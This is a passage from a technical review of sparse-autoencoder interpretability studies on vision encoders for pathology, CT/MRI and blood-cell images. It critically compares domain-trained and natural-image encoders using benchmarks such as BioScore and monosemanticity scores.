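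Kim and colleagues ran three such experiments with Virchow2. Their SAE has 40,960 features, with 30 active on each tile. They trained it on about 120 million tiles covering 32 cancer types, and it explains just over 80 percent of the variance in the embeddings.

The first experiment ranked features by their contribution to a detector for breast cancer in lymph nodes. Removing the top five changed the prediction from tumour to normal in more than 80 percent of 1,000 images. The detector therefore relies on a small number of features, but this is weak evidence about what they represent, because the ranking selected them for their effect on the prediction. The second most important feature responded to a mixture of lymphocytes and tumour cells, so even an influential feature need not represent a single concept.

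The second experiment is more convincing because the concept's name did predict the result. Tissue sometimes folds over when a technician prepares a slide, and these folds are unrelated to cancer. Kim and colleagues used 2,000 hand-labelled tiles to find five features for folds. They then trained a tumour classifier on data in which folds appeared with normal tissue, and tested it on data in which folds appeared with tumours. The classifier found only 61 percent of the tumours in the test data, compared with 99 percent in validation data that had the same bias as the training data. When they set those five features to zero, without retraining the classifier, it found 95 percent of the tumours in the test data.

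This is good evidence that the five features carry most of the information about folds that the classifier was using. But the main results don't include the rate of false alarms. The classifier had learned to treat folds as a sign of normal tissue, so removing the features makes it more likely to report a tumour in any folded tile, including a healthy one.

In the third experiment, they amplified lymphocyte features in breast tumours to imitate a treatment that gives patients more of these cells. (The paper gives the number of features as ten in one place and five in another.) A survival model then predicted lower risk for the 76 test patients. This is the expected direction if lymphocytes are a good sign, but it is evidence about the survival model, not about whether the treatment works. The reported statistics are also inconsistent. With 76 patients in each group, the test statistic in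 the paper would give a p-value of about 0.0005, not the reported $4\times10^{-31}$.

Kim and colleagues trained an image generator to draw a tile from its embedding, so that the pathologists could see what each change meant. Amplifying a lymphocyte feature produced pictures with more lymphocytes, which supports the label. But the generator learned from real tissue, so it may also add things that usually occur alongside the amplified feature. For example, amplifying a plasma-cell feature might produce inflamed tissue in general, even if the feature is specific to plasma cells.

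Kim and colleagues trained an SAE only on Virchow2, so their results can't show whether an encoder trained on photographs would allow the same edits. A direct comparison could start with linear probes for plasma cells on PLUTO and DINO. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both probes have an AUC of 0.95, and that removing the best single feature lowers PLUTO's to 0.70 and DINO's to 0.93. Both encoders would then have the information, but only PLUTO would hold most of it in one feature. The comparison would also require removing other features with similar activation strengths, to measure how much any removal lowers the AUC.

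### Changing the image instead

Finding out what makes a feature respond requires changing the image, because editing the embedding only tests what a classifier does with the feature. Klotz and colleagues built pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one labelled property, such as whether a bird's belly is plain or striped. They check whether the features already matched to "striped belly" switch on when the stripes appear, and whether those matched to "plain belly" switch off.

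Larger dictionaries tended to match the labels better but respond less reliably to these changes, so some of the extra matches were probably with things that merely accompany the concept. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend moderately sized dictionaries. The same problem is a reason not to judge PLUTO and DINO by correlation alone, particularly with wide dictionaries.

For tissue, the most useful pair of images would be a tile with plasma cells and a copy in which lymphocytes replace them and nothing else changes. A plasma-cell feature should switch off, while a feature for inflammation or dark nuclei should hardly change. The edited cells would have to look real to a pathologist, since an encoder might otherwise respond to traces of the editing. The two scans of each core in Witte and colleagues' study are a simpler version of this comparison, showing the same tissue on different scanners.

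### Which check answers which doubt

Le and colleagues used so many slides that chance is unlikely to explain their plasma-cell feature, and their analysis of PLUTO's layers makes a scanner effect less likely. They did not test the other explanations in the table.

| Doubt about the feature | Check | Result that would confirm the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Any network would produce it | Train an SAE on an untrained encoder | A similar correlation |
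| It is the luckiest of thousands | Shuffle the counts between slides | A similar correlation |
| SAE training added nothing | Use a random dictionary on the same encoder | A similar correlation |
| The encoder and the counting model make the same mistakes | Use hand counts or gene expression | A much lower correlation for PLUTO, with little change for DINO |
| It follows stain, scanner or hospital | Compute correlations within held-out hospitals and scan slides twice | A correlation near zero within hospitals, or activations that change with the scanner |
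| It follows inflammation in general | Replace plasma cells with lymphocytes in the image | Little change in activation |
| Predictions do not depend on it | Remove it from the embedding | No more change than after removing other features |

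## Eleven encoders tested against gene expression

Le and colleagues compared one pathology encoder with one natural-image encoder and took their cell counts from another model. In a November 2026 preprint, Vilars and colleagues improved on both points by testing eight pathology encoders and three natural-image encoders and locating cells by the genes active in them. Their benchmark, BioScore, measures how well each encoder's SAE features track 52 cell types. Every pathology encoder scored higher than every natural-image encoder. The gap is wide for plasma cells but disappears for T cells and B cells, the two main kinds of lymphocyte.

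### Locating cells by their genes

The tissue comes from a public dataset of 31 human tissue sections, which Giraud-Sauveur, Blampey and colleagues (2026) describe in *STHELAR, a multi-tissue dataset linking spatial transcriptomics and histology*. On each section, an instrument called Xenium had recorded the positions of individual RNA transcripts, the copies a cell makes of the genes it is using. The instrument covered between 280 and 5,101 genes, depending on the section. The researchers aligned the transcript positions with an image of the same section in the standard stain.

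Vilars and colleagues used 27 of these sections, from 13 organs. They cut each image into tiles 120 micrometres wide, counted the transcripts of each gene in every tile, and then dropped the 3.6 percent of tiles with fewer than 20 transcripts.

They then compiled a list of cell identities to look for, each a cell type or state defined by a few marker genes. They started from CellMarker 3.0, a database of published marker genes, and kept the gene sets that Xenium could measure and that were active on the sections. They merged sets whose maps over the tissue correlated at 0.6 or more. After a final check of where each set was active, 52 identities remained, 31 of them immune cells. Two are plasma cells, one defined by the genes MZB1, IGKC and JCHAIN and the other by SDC1, CD38, MZB1 and TNFRSF17. The activity of an identity's genes gives a map with one value per tile, and the test is whether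 any of an encoder's features has a similar map.

### From features to a score

Vilars and colleagues trained SAEs for every encoder on the same 1.29 million tiles, taken from the 27 sections and 72 slides in public cancer collections. They clustered features with similar dictionary directions into 3,000 groups per encoder to remove the advantage of a larger dictionary. Each group has about two features on average for CLIP and about seven for Virchow.

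Each group then gets a quality score for each identity:

$$Q=\rho-3U$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the group's activation and the identity's map, and $U$ is the impurity, which increases as the group becomes less specific to that identity. The quality is the correlation minus three times the impurity, and the match for each identity is the group with the highest quality. BioScore averages the quality of the matches, with weights that balance the families of cells.

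As an invented example, suppose group A correlates with the plasma-cell map at 0.60 and has an impurity of 0.10, while group B correlates at 0.50 and has an impurity of 0.02. A's quality is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 and B's is 0.50 − 0.06 = 0.44, so B is the match despite its lower correlation. UNI's actual match for the first plasma-cell identity has a correlation of 0.59 and a quality of 0.43, which implies an impurity of about 0.05.

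This score avoids a weakness of the entropy measure that Le and colleagues used, because a group that follows nothing well can't get a high score just by being specific. The penalty also discourages general groups, such as one for inflammation, from matching many identities. Depending on the encoder, the 52 identities match 46 to 51 different groups with the penalty and only 34 to 43 without it. The encoders rank almost the same either way.

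### The ranking

*CellPath-Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes of most of these encoders, so readers can check whether the larger ones score higher.

| Encoder | Pretraining images | Parameters (millions) | Embedding length | BioScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | tissue | 632 | 2,560 | 0.371 |
| H-Optimus-1 | tissue | 1,100 | 1,536 | 0.369 |
| UNI2 | tissue | 632 | 1,536 | 0.361 |
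| Virchow2 | tissue | 632 | 2,560 | 0.356 |
| UNI | tissue | 304 | 1,024 | 0.356 |
| Prov-GigaPath | tissue | 1,100 | 1,536 | 0.354 |
| Phikon-v2 | tissue | 304 | 1,024 | 0.331 |
| CHIEF | tissue | 28 | 768 | 0.299 |
| DINOv3-L | web images | about 300 | 1,024 | 0.232 |
| DINOv2-L | web images | about 300 | 1,024 | 0.223 |
| CLIP | captioned web images | about 300 | 768 | 0.214 |

Size doesn't explain the gap, although five of the eight pathology encoders are larger than any of the natural-image encoders. CHIEF's encoder has less than a tenth of DINOv3-L's parameters but scores 0.067 higher. UNI2 has twice as many parameters as UNI and scores only 0.005 higher.

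Vilars and colleagues also found that each pathology encoder beat each natural-image encoder on 77 to 94 percent of the identities. All 24 differences stayed significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The test somewhat overstates their significance because it treats the 52 identities as independent, when several macrophage identities, for example, share the marker genes CD68 and CD163.

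### How much the result depends on the method

The two families' scores stay separate under every change of method that Vilars and colleagues tried. The table gives the lowest and highest scores in each family. The two rows with other dictionary sizes use single features instead of groups, because the smallest dictionaries have fewer than 3,000 active features.

| Setting | Eight pathology encoders | Three natural-image encoders |
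|---|---|---|
| Main setting | 0.299–0.371 | 0.214–0.232 |
| Dictionary half as large | 0.277–0.378 | 0.188–0.208 |
| Dictionary twice as large | 0.315–0.378 | 0.226–0.249 |
| Rank correlation instead of ordinary correlation | 0.251–0.301 | 0.205–0.209 |
| Tiles 60 micrometres wide, for training and scoring | 0.212–0.311 | 0.116–0.140 |
| No SAE, using the embedding's main axes of variation | 0.123–0.206 | 0.054–0.092 |

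The pathology encoders still lead when rank correlation replaces ordinary correlation, but their average lead shrinks from 0.126 to 0.072. Ordinary correlation gives a lot of weight to the few tiles where an identity is most active, so part of the lead comes from following these peaks.

Dictionary size affects the two families differently. DINOv2-L's score rises from 0.188 to 0.238 as its dictionary grows from 4 to 16 times the embedding length, while UNI's stays near 0.36. A comparison using only a small dictionary would therefore exaggerate the gap between them. But each doubling of the dictionary raises DINOv2-L's score by less than the last, so an even larger one seems unlikely to close the gap.

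Treating each SAE feature as its own group changes no encoder's score by more than 0.008 and leaves the ranking the same. The results therefore also apply to single features, which Le and colleagues made their claim about.

Poor reconstruction can't explain the natural-image encoders' low scores either. With 64 active features per tile, the SAE explains 93 percent of the variance in DINOv2-L's embeddings and only 80 percent in UNI's. About a third of DINOv2-L's features never fire or fire on fewer than one tile in 100,000, compared with none of UNI's, but that still leaves DINOv2-L with about 5,500 useful features.

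Vilars and colleagues trained five SAEs per encoder in the main setting, each with a different random seed. Each encoder's score has a standard deviation of at most 0.014 across seeds, and the three natural-image encoders come last with every seed. Results for single identities vary more. CHIEF's quality score for the hormone-producing cells of the pancreas ranges from 0.14 to 0.43, apparently because only some of its SAEs learn a feature for them. The per-identity figures below are averages over the five seeds.

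### The closest pair: UNI and DINOv2-L

UNI and DINOv2-L are the most closely matched pair among the eleven encoders. Both are large vision transformers with about 300 million parameters and 1,024-dimensional embeddings, so their SAEs have the same number of features. Chen, Ding and colleagues trained UNI with the DINOv2 method on 100 million tissue tiles from about 100,000 slides (*A General-Purpose Self-Supervised Model for Computational Pathology*, 2023). DINOv2-L was trained on 142 million web images.

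UNI and DINOv2-L still differ in two ways. UNI cuts an image into squares 16 pixels wide and DINOv2-L into squares 14 pixels wide, so DINOv2-L processes slightly finer detail. Oquab and colleagues trained DINOv2-L to imitate their model with 1.1 billion parameters, whereas UNI was trained without a larger model. If either difference matters, it should help DINOv2-L, so neither is likely to explain UNI's lead. UNI and DINOv2-L are much more closely matched than PLUTO and the small DINO in Le and colleagues' study.

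UNI scores 0.356 and DINOv2-L 0.223. Weighting all 52 identities equally gives a similar difference, about 0.28 against 0.18. UNI's match has the higher correlation on 41 identities and DINOv2-L's on nine, with two ties. This is the best evidence so far that training on tissue, with nearly everything else equal, gives an encoder more features that follow particular cells. Each encoder comes from a single pretraining run, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

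### Which cells separate the two families

On 24 of the 52 identities, the pathology encoders' average correlation is more than 0.1 higher than the natural-image encoders'. The gap is widest for the hormone-producing cells of the pancreas, which sit in small clusters called islets. The pathology encoders average 0.57 on these cells and the natural-image encoders 0.09. On one pancreatic section, Virchow's matched group fires on the scattered islets, while DINOv3-L's doesn't fire at all. Basal cells, which form the bottom layer of many linings, show a similar gap (0.41 against 0.09).

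The gap is at most 0.05 on 14 identities, for different reasons:

| Situation | Identities | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both families follow the cells well | 7 | T cells, B cells, fat cells, ovarian cancer cells |
| Both follow them weakly | 3 | Cells lining blood vessels |
| Neither follows them | 4 | Mast cells, natural killer cells |

Training on tissue therefore doesn't guarantee that an encoder will have a feature for a given cell type, and encoders can learn features for some cell types without it. Fat cells are large and nearly empty in the standard stain, so it's unsurprising that an encoder trained on photographs separates them from other tissue. Mast cells are small and usually scattered, and the best groups from the pathology encoders correlate with them at only 0.01 to 0.07.

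The pathology encoders also differ widely. Six of them have a group that correlates with tissue-resident macrophages at 0.40 or more, but Phikon-v2 reaches only 0.10 and CHIEF 0.03, hardly better than the natural-image encoders. Testing only one pathology encoder could easily have given the wrong impression of what training on tissue produces.

The gap in quality is smaller for immune cells (0.08 on average) than for epithelial cells (0.18) or the specialised working cells of an organ (0.20). Vilars and colleagues suggest that many immune cells are too small and scattered to have much effect on the embedding of a 120-micrometre tile. If so, halving the tile width should help, but correlations fall for 78 percent of combinations of identity and encoder with 60-micrometre tiles. Plasma cells are an exception, with better correlations on the smaller tiles for most of the pathology encoders.

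### The linear probe ranks the encoders similarly

Vilars and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict each identity's map from the whole embedding. They first reduced every embedding to its 256 main components, so that longer embeddings had no advantage. They trained the probe on all but one of the identity's sections and tested it on the one left out. This method requires at least two sections in which that identity's cells are clearly concentrated, which 27 of the 52 identities have.

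The probe's correlations average 0.44 to 0.54 for the pathology encoders and 0.33 to 0.35 for the natural-image encoders. On the same 27 identities, the matched groups average 0.31 to 0.37 for the pathology encoders and 0.21 to 0.23 for the natural-image encoders. A single group usually correlates less well with a cell identity than a probe on the full embedding does, as Kantamneni and colleagues found for language models.

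The probe and BioScore rank the eleven encoders similarly. They put 50 of the 55 possible pairs of encoders in the same order and five in opposite orders, which gives a Kendall's tau of (50 − 5)/55 = 0.82. But 24 of the 50 agreeing pairs consist of one pathology and one natural-image encoder. Without those, tau is (26 − 5)/31 = 0.68. The agreement is good evidence that the two families differ, and weaker evidence about the order within each family.

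The best pathology encoder for a single identity often differs between the two methods. The median rank correlation between them is 0.26 according to the per-identity figures, although the main text gives 0.33. Someone choosing an encoder for a particular cell type should therefore test encoders on that cell type.

### Missing, spread out or equally present

The probe can distinguish different senses in which an encoder might "lack" a concept. The table compares UNI and DINOv2-L on eight identities.

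| Identity | UNI, probe | UNI, matched group | DINOv2-L, probe | DINOv2-L, matched group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma cells (MZB1, IGKC, JCHAIN) | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Plasma cells (SDC1, CD38 and others) | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Basal cells | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Cytotoxic T cells | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| T cells | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| B cells | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
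| Fat cells | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Pancreatic islet cells | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

DINOv2-L does badly on both measures for plasma cells and basal cells. Its embeddings seem to contain little of the information in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

But for cytotoxic T cells, which kill infected or cancerous cells, the probe does almost as well on DINOv2-L as on UNI, while DINOv2-L's best group reaches only 0.22. DINOv3-L shows the same pattern, with 0.52 for the probe and 0.19 for the best group. These photograph-trained encoders have most of the information, but no single group isolates it. Someone who looked only at SAE features would wrongly conclude that the encoders capture little about these cells.

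A low probe score isn't always reliable evidence that an encoder lacks information about a cell type. For islet cells, UNI's probe reaches a correlation of only 0.33, half that of UNI's own matched group. The probe is tested on a section left out of its training, and few sections contain islets to learn from. The matched group's test is easier, because Vilars and colleagues choose the group on the same tiles they use to score it. DINOv2-L's probe score of 0.13 therefore doesn't show on its own that the model has no information about islets. The evidence is stronger for plasma cells, because the same kind of probe works well for them on the pathology encoders.

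### Plasma cells support the 2024 claim, but lymphocytes do not

BioScore supports Le and colleagues on plasma cells. Matched groups from the eight pathology encoders correlate at 0.34 to 0.59 on the two plasma-cell identities, compared with 0.14 to 0.25 for the natural-image encoders. The probe gives 0.35 to 0.70 for the pathology encoders and 0.03 to 0.27 for the natural-image encoders. The labels come from gene transcripts, so the gap can't be due to mistakes that PLUTO shares with PathExplore, the model that counted cells for Le and colleagues. The gap widens on 60-micrometre tiles, where the quality score on the first identity is 0.47 for UNI and 0.06 for DINOv2-L.

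The probe results also make it unlikely that the three natural-image encoders hold the information about plasma cells in a form that no single feature isolates, a possibility that Le and colleagues left open. However, both the probe and the SAE use one embedding per tile, and an earlier layer or the vectors of single squares could contain more of this information.

The results for lymphocytes conflict. Le and colleagues found a PLUTO feature that correlated with lymphocyte counts at 0.63, but only weak correlations for DINO. In BioScore, matched groups correlate with T cells at 0.51 to 0.73 in the pathology encoders and 0.52 to 0.65 in the natural-image encoders. For B cells, the ranges are 0.42 to 0.69 and 0.46 to 0.59, respectively. Features that correlate with lymphocytes are therefore not unique to encoders trained on tissue.

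The natural-image encoders that Vilars and colleagues chose may be better than Le and colleagues' baseline, a small network trained on 1.2 million photographs. Magnification is a less likely reason, because the 60-micrometre tiles have about the same resolution as Le and colleagues' images and their T-cell quality scores are still close (0.57 for UNI and 0.53 for DINOv2-L).

The T-cell and B-cell groups may not respond to individual cells. CHIEF, the weakest pathology encoder overall, has the groups that follow both identities best. It was trained on tissue at 10× magnification, half that of the tiles in the main setting, and at 10× a lymphocyte covers only a few pixels. This suggests that its groups respond to the dense, dark texture of tissue packed with lymphocytes. Photographs contain many dense, speckled textures, so a natural-image encoder could plausibly have a feature that also responds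 to this tissue. The pathology encoders still have more precise information about these cells, with probe scores of 0.81 to 0.90 against 0.74 to 0.77 for the natural-image encoders.

DINOv3-L's best quality score for T cells was 0.62 with SAE features and 0.16 when Vilars and colleagues instead used the main axes of variation in the embeddings. So the encoder had a direction that follows T cells, but it wasn't one of the directions along which its embeddings vary most.

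BioScore can't test all five of Le and colleagues' cell types, because none of the 52 identities is an ordinary fibroblast. This matters little for the dispute, since PLUTO's best feature for fibroblasts reached only 0.21. The natural-image encoders follow ovarian cancer cells almost as well as the pathology encoders do (0.60 against 0.64), but do much worse on cancer cells with stem-like markers (0.18 against 0.54 for one such identity).

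### Another benchmark finds less separation

Zhao and colleagues used 25 Xenium sections from the same company's public collection to test two versions of DINOv3 and 28 encoders trained on pathology data. They trained linear probes on the embedding at each nucleus's position to sort about seven million cells into nine classes. The scores are F1 in percent, averaged so that every class counts equally.

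| Encoder | Test on another part of the same section | Test on a new section of the same organ | Test on a new organ |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 34.7 | 26.3 | 22.6 |
| DINOv3-L | 30.4 | 24.0 | 18.4 |
| CHIEF's encoder | 31.1 | 22.5 | 17.8 |

UNI scores higher than DINOv3-L in all three tests, but CHIEF's encoder does so only within a section and scores slightly lower on new sections. Three other pathology encoders, MUSK, PLIP and OmiCLIP, score below DINOv3-L on both new sections and new organs. These three learned from images paired with text or gene data, often from much smaller collections than UNI's. The complete separation in BioScore therefore depends partly on which pathology encoders Vilars and colleagues included.

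Zhao and colleagues also provide a check on using one embedding per tile. Within a section, averaging the vectors of all the squares gives 26.4 for UNI and 24.3 for DINOv3-L. Reading the vector at the nucleus instead raises both scores, but widens UNI's lead from about two points to more than four. So averaging doesn't seem to hide cell-level detail that would let DINOv3-L catch up. These are overall scores, so they don't show whether this holds for plasma cells.

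### Slides seen in training and missing baselines

Some pathology encoders could have an advantage if their pretraining included the sections used for scoring. Chen and colleagues show how large such an effect can be in classifying kidney cancers. A classifier built on REMEDIS, a tissue encoder pretrained on nearly all the slides in TCGA, had a balanced accuracy of 97.3 percent on TCGA slides but 79.0 percent on slides from elsewhere. With UNI, which wasn't pretrained on TCGA, accuracy was 94.7 percent on TCGA slides and 96.3 percent on the others.

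Overlap between UNI's training data and the scoring data is unlikely to explain its lead over DINOv2-L in BioScore. UNI's training slides came from two Boston hospitals and from GTEx, a public collection of tissue from organ donors, whereas the scoring sections came from the website of 10x Genomics, the company that makes Xenium. The SAEs for all eleven encoders did train on the scoring sections, which may raise every score somewhat.

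The small number of sections is a more serious limit. Each plasma-cell identity occurs on only five of them, so a feature that responded to a peculiarity of one section could get a high correlation. Agreement between eight pathology encoders doesn't remove this problem, because all eight were tested on the same five sections.

Some of the lowest correlations may come only from picking the best of 3,000 groups. For the second plasma-cell identity, DINOv3-L's best group reaches 0.15, but a probe tested on unseen sections reaches only 0.03.

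All eleven encoders were trained, so the comparison has no untrained baseline. One is most needed for T cells, B cells and fat cells, where the natural-image encoders do as well as the pathology encoders. Both groups may be detecting a texture that any network of that design would pick up, even without training.

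## Evidence outside pathology: CT and MRI scans, blood cells, microscopy and fish

BioScore ranked every pathology encoder above every natural-image encoder on tissue slides, but in a similar comparison on CT and MRI scans, DINOv3, which learned from web images, scored higher than the biomedical encoder BiomedParse. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp and colleagues trained SAEs on both encoders and scored how consistently the features of each respond to particular organs.

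### Two encoders and an untrained control

Wesp and colleagues used 909,873 two-dimensional images from 1,228 CT and 616 MRI scans, collected at ten institutions. They kept all the scans from three institutions for testing. Each image is labeled with the organs it shows, out of 121 possible labels.

BiomedParse returns 1,536 numbers per image and DINOv3 returns 1,024. This DINOv3 is a vision transformer with the same embedding length as the large DINOv3 in BioScore, so the two are probably the same encoder. The third encoder is a copy of BiomedParse with random weights.

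Wesp and colleagues used Matryoshka SAEs, each with four nested dictionaries. In the largest configuration, the first 128 features have to reconstruct the embedding on their own, then the first 512, the first 2,048, and finally all 8,192. This encourages the early features to cover broad properties and leaves the details to later ones. They trained 32 SAEs per encoder, combining four sets of dictionary sizes with eight levels of sparsity. All the encoders got the same settings, so BiomedParse's longer embedding didn't give it a larger dictionary.

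The ranges in the table cover the 32 settings.

| Measure | BiomedParse | DINOv3 | Untrained BiomedParse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying anatomy from the whole embedding (AUC) | 0.907 | 0.912 | not reported |
| Share of variance the SAE explains | 0.890–0.941 | 0.649–0.841 | 0.587–0.915 |
| Monosemanticity score | 0.036–0.394 | 0.356–0.714 | 0.038–0.202 |
| Share of the AUC that ten features keep | 87.8% | 82.4% | not reported |
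| Descriptions that a judge model matched | 70 of 100 | 83 of 100 | not tested |

The two trained encoders are almost equally good for classifying anatomy, so they seem to hold about the same amount of information about it. If DINOv3's features are easier to interpret, the reason is probably how it arranges this information.

The untrained encoder again shows that good reconstruction is weak evidence that features are meaningful. Its SAEs explain up to 91.5 percent of the variance, more than any of DINOv3's, but classifiers built on their features reach an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.65.

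### A score that favours images with few organs

The monosemanticity score of a feature $f$ is coherence times specificity:

$$M(f)=C(f)\,S(f),\qquad S(f)=1-\frac{H(p)}{\log 121}$$

Both parts depend on the ten images that activate the feature most. Coherence $C$ measures how similar their lists of organs are. It is the number of organs that two images share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, averaged over all pairs. An image with liver, spleen and stomach and another with liver, spleen and left kidney share two organs out of four, which gives 0.5. For specificity $S$, Wesp and colleagues count how often each organ appears in the ten images and compute the entropy $H$ of these counts. Specificity is 1 if only one organ appears and 0 if all 121 appear equally often. The score for an SAE is the average $M$ of its ten best features.

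Specificity penalises a feature for responding to a crowded part of the body. Suppose a feature's top ten images are identical slices that each show the same ten organs. No feature could be more consistent, and its coherence is 1. But each organ accounts for a tenth of the count, so the entropy is $\log 10$ and the score is

$$M=1\times\left(1-\frac{\log 10}{\log 121}\right)\approx0.52$$

The maximum score falls as the number of organs in each slice rises.

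| Organs in each slice | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.38 |

A perfect detector for a single organ can score even lower. Suppose a feature fires on every slice that shows the spleen and on no others. Its top ten slices come from different patients and different heights in the body, and each shows the spleen and nine other organs. If each pair of these slices has five organs in common, the pair shows 15 organs in total, so the coherence is 5/15, or 1/3. The specificity is again at most 0.52, so the score is at most 0.17, which is lower than the untrained network's best score (0.202).

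DINOv3's best score of 0.714 is therefore possible only if the top images of its ten best features show, on average, the equivalent of about four organs or fewer. BiomedParse's best score of 0.394 could come either from features that respond inconsistently or from perfectly consistent features on slices with about 18 organs.

Both encoders processed the same images, so this flaw doesn't explain DINOv3's lead. If BiomedParse had ten features that fired consistently on slices of the head, for example, where few organs are visible, it would have scored well too. The result is good evidence that DINOv3 has more features of this kind, but much weaker evidence about the chest and abdomen, where most of the organs are.

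A second problem is that the top ten images may come from one patient. A scan supplies about 490 images on average, and neighbouring slices show nearly the same organs. A feature that responds to one patient's metal implant could fire on ten adjacent slices and get a coherence near 1. Wesp and colleagues describe no limit on the number of images per scan. Without one, the measure may favour DINOv3. In the dictionaries they selected for closer study, the median feature at the deepest level fires on only 152 images for DINOv3, few enough to come from a single scan, compared with about 1,200 for BiomedParse.

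The untrained network also scores closer to BiomedParse than Wesp and colleagues suggest. It scores well below both trained encoders, as they describe, only when the best settings are compared. BiomedParse's lowest score (0.036) is no higher than the untrained network's (0.038). The comparison doesn't include an untrained version of DINOv3, so part of DINOv3's advantage could come from its architecture.

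### Descriptions, feature counts and ten-feature classifiers

Wesp and colleagues also tested whether a model could describe the features. They took the 100 features with the highest monosemanticity scores from one SAE per encoder. For each feature, they picked five varied images from its top 20 and gave them to MedGemma 27B, a medical model that handles images and text, along with details such as the type of scan and the patient's age. MedGemma wrote a description of what the images had in common. In a separate run, it was given the same images with five descriptions, one of them correct, and ranked the descriptions by how well they fitted the images. The correct description came first for 83 of DINOv3's features and 70 of BiomedParse's, while guessing would give 20.

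This difference is only moderately strong evidence. If the features are independent, a gap of 13 points has a standard error of about 6. The two SAEs also differed in sparsity, because Wesp and colleagues chose each one by a combined ranking of monosemanticity and classification. At full size, the chosen SAE for BiomedParse has an average of 160 active features per image, and the one for DINOv3 has 40. Sparser SAEs generally had higher monosemanticity scores in this study, so DINOv3's lead might have been smaller at equal sparsity.

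The wrong descriptions came from other features of the same encoder, so an encoder with similar features can score lower even if each feature responds to a single concept. For example, if an encoder has ten features for chest CT, a wrong description may fit the images as well as the correct one. The judge also saw the same images that the description was based on, so the test doesn't show whether a description predicts which new images will activate the feature.

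At the deepest level of the selected dictionaries, BiomedParse has 2,610 features that are more coherent than the average for random sets of images, while DINOv3 has 2,361. This is an easy threshold to pass, since a meaningless feature would exceed it about half the time. Still, the result suggests that DINOv3's lead comes from its best few features and may not extend to the whole dictionary.

BiomedParse also does better than DINOv3 when a classifier can use only ten features. It keeps 87.8 percent of its AUC, or about 0.80, while DINOv3 keeps 82.4 percent, or about 0.75. These percentages overstate how much performance is kept, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and would count as keeping 55 percent. Counting only the AUC above 0.5, BiomedParse keeps about 73 percent and DINOv3 about 61 percent. So a few BiomedParse features carry more of the information about anatomy than a few DINOv3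 features do, even though BiomedParse's best features get lower monosemanticity scores.

Wesp and colleagues came closest to finding a missing concept when they searched for images using text. A language model matched the query "Axial CT of the abdomen and retroperitoneum in an elderly patient" to feature descriptions, and the search returned the images that best fitted those features. DINOv3 had three features for abdominal CT, and its search returned images of the right part of the body. BiomedParse had no CT-specific abdominal feature, and its search returned images of the chest. Here the domain model seems to lack a concept that the natural-image model has, the reverse of Le and colleagues' finding. But this was one query on one SAE per encoder, and a different random seed could have given BiomedParse the missing feature.

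### Does richness matter more than domain?

Wesp and colleagues conclude that "representational richness matters more than domain alignment for interpretability". But they don't measure richness separately, and they infer that DINOv3's representation is richer mainly from its features. The two encoders perform nearly equally on anatomical classification, the only measure of how much the embeddings contain. The conclusion could still be right, but at least three other explanations fit the results.

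The first is the training method. *BiomedParse* (2024) describes a model that finds, outlines and names 82 types of object in nine kinds of biomedical image. It learned from labelled outlines and text, whereas DINOv3 learned from images alone. Wesp and colleagues call both self-supervised, which is wrong for BiomedParse. An encoder trained to outline objects must represent what is where in the image, but this training may do little to help it summarise the whole image well in one vector. DINOv3's crop matching trains such a summary directly, and Wesp and colleagues used one embedding per image.

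The amount of training data also differs. *Toward AI-Assisted Poultry Coccidiosis Diagnosis* (2026), which tests BiomedParse on chicken parasites, reports that BiomedParse was trained on over 6 million combinations of image, outline and text. DINOv3's web collection has 1,689 million images. This difference could be part of what Wesp and colleagues mean by richness, but if so, a domain model with as much data might be just as rich.

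There is evidence that training methods can produce gaps of this size without any difference in domain. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained Matryoshka SAEs on DINOv3 and on Perception Encoder, a natural-image model that, like CLIP, learned to match images with text. They tested how well single features located 151 kinds of object and surface in everyday photographs. The average precision was 0.389 for DINOv3 and 0.110 for Perception Encoder. (Average precision is 1 if every image square that shows the object ranks above every square that doesn't.) Beattie and colleagues attribute the gap to the training objective, but the two encoders also learned from different images, and they may not have used Perception Encoder's best layer. DINOv3 may also be an unusually good encoder for SAEs.

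A second explanation is that BiomedParse isn't specialised enough. It was trained on nine kinds of image, ranging well beyond CT and MRI, so it is less specialised for these scans than UNI is for tissue. An encoder trained by DINOv3's method on CT and MRI alone might score higher than both BiomedParse and DINOv3.

The third concerns the concepts tested. The labels cover only organs, and Wesp and colleagues note that the dataset excludes pathological cases. Most organs are large and have clear outlines, and photographs contain many shapes like that. Radiologists also need to recognise small tumours, early bleeding and faint scarring, which seem more likely to require specialised training. The two main comparisons could therefore both be right. BioScore's natural-image encoders also did well on some cell types, such as fat cells, and badly on others, such as plasma cells.

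The CT and MRI study disproves the claim that a domain model always has more interpretable features than a natural-image model, at least by its own measure. But it can't show whether pretraining on medical images helps or harms interpretability, because BiomedParse and DINOv3 differ in many other ways.

### What experts recognise in the features of domain models

Several other studies have each trained dictionaries on a single domain-specific model. They found features that experts can recognise, but they didn't test a natural-image model on the same images, so they can't show that domain pretraining produced those features.

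In *CytoSAE*, Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on DinoBloom-B using 41,906 images of single blood cells. They used the vectors of individual image squares, so they could see which part of a cell activates a feature. Two of the features respond to the granules inside eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. Both features also respond to these granules in images from other datasets, including bone marrow images.

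Dasdelen and colleagues then counted how often each feature fired across each person's cells, for 189 people who either had one of four genetic subtypes of leukaemia or were healthy donors. A linear classifier using only these counts sorted people into the five groups with a weighted F1 of 0.83, similar to that of a deep network designed for the task.

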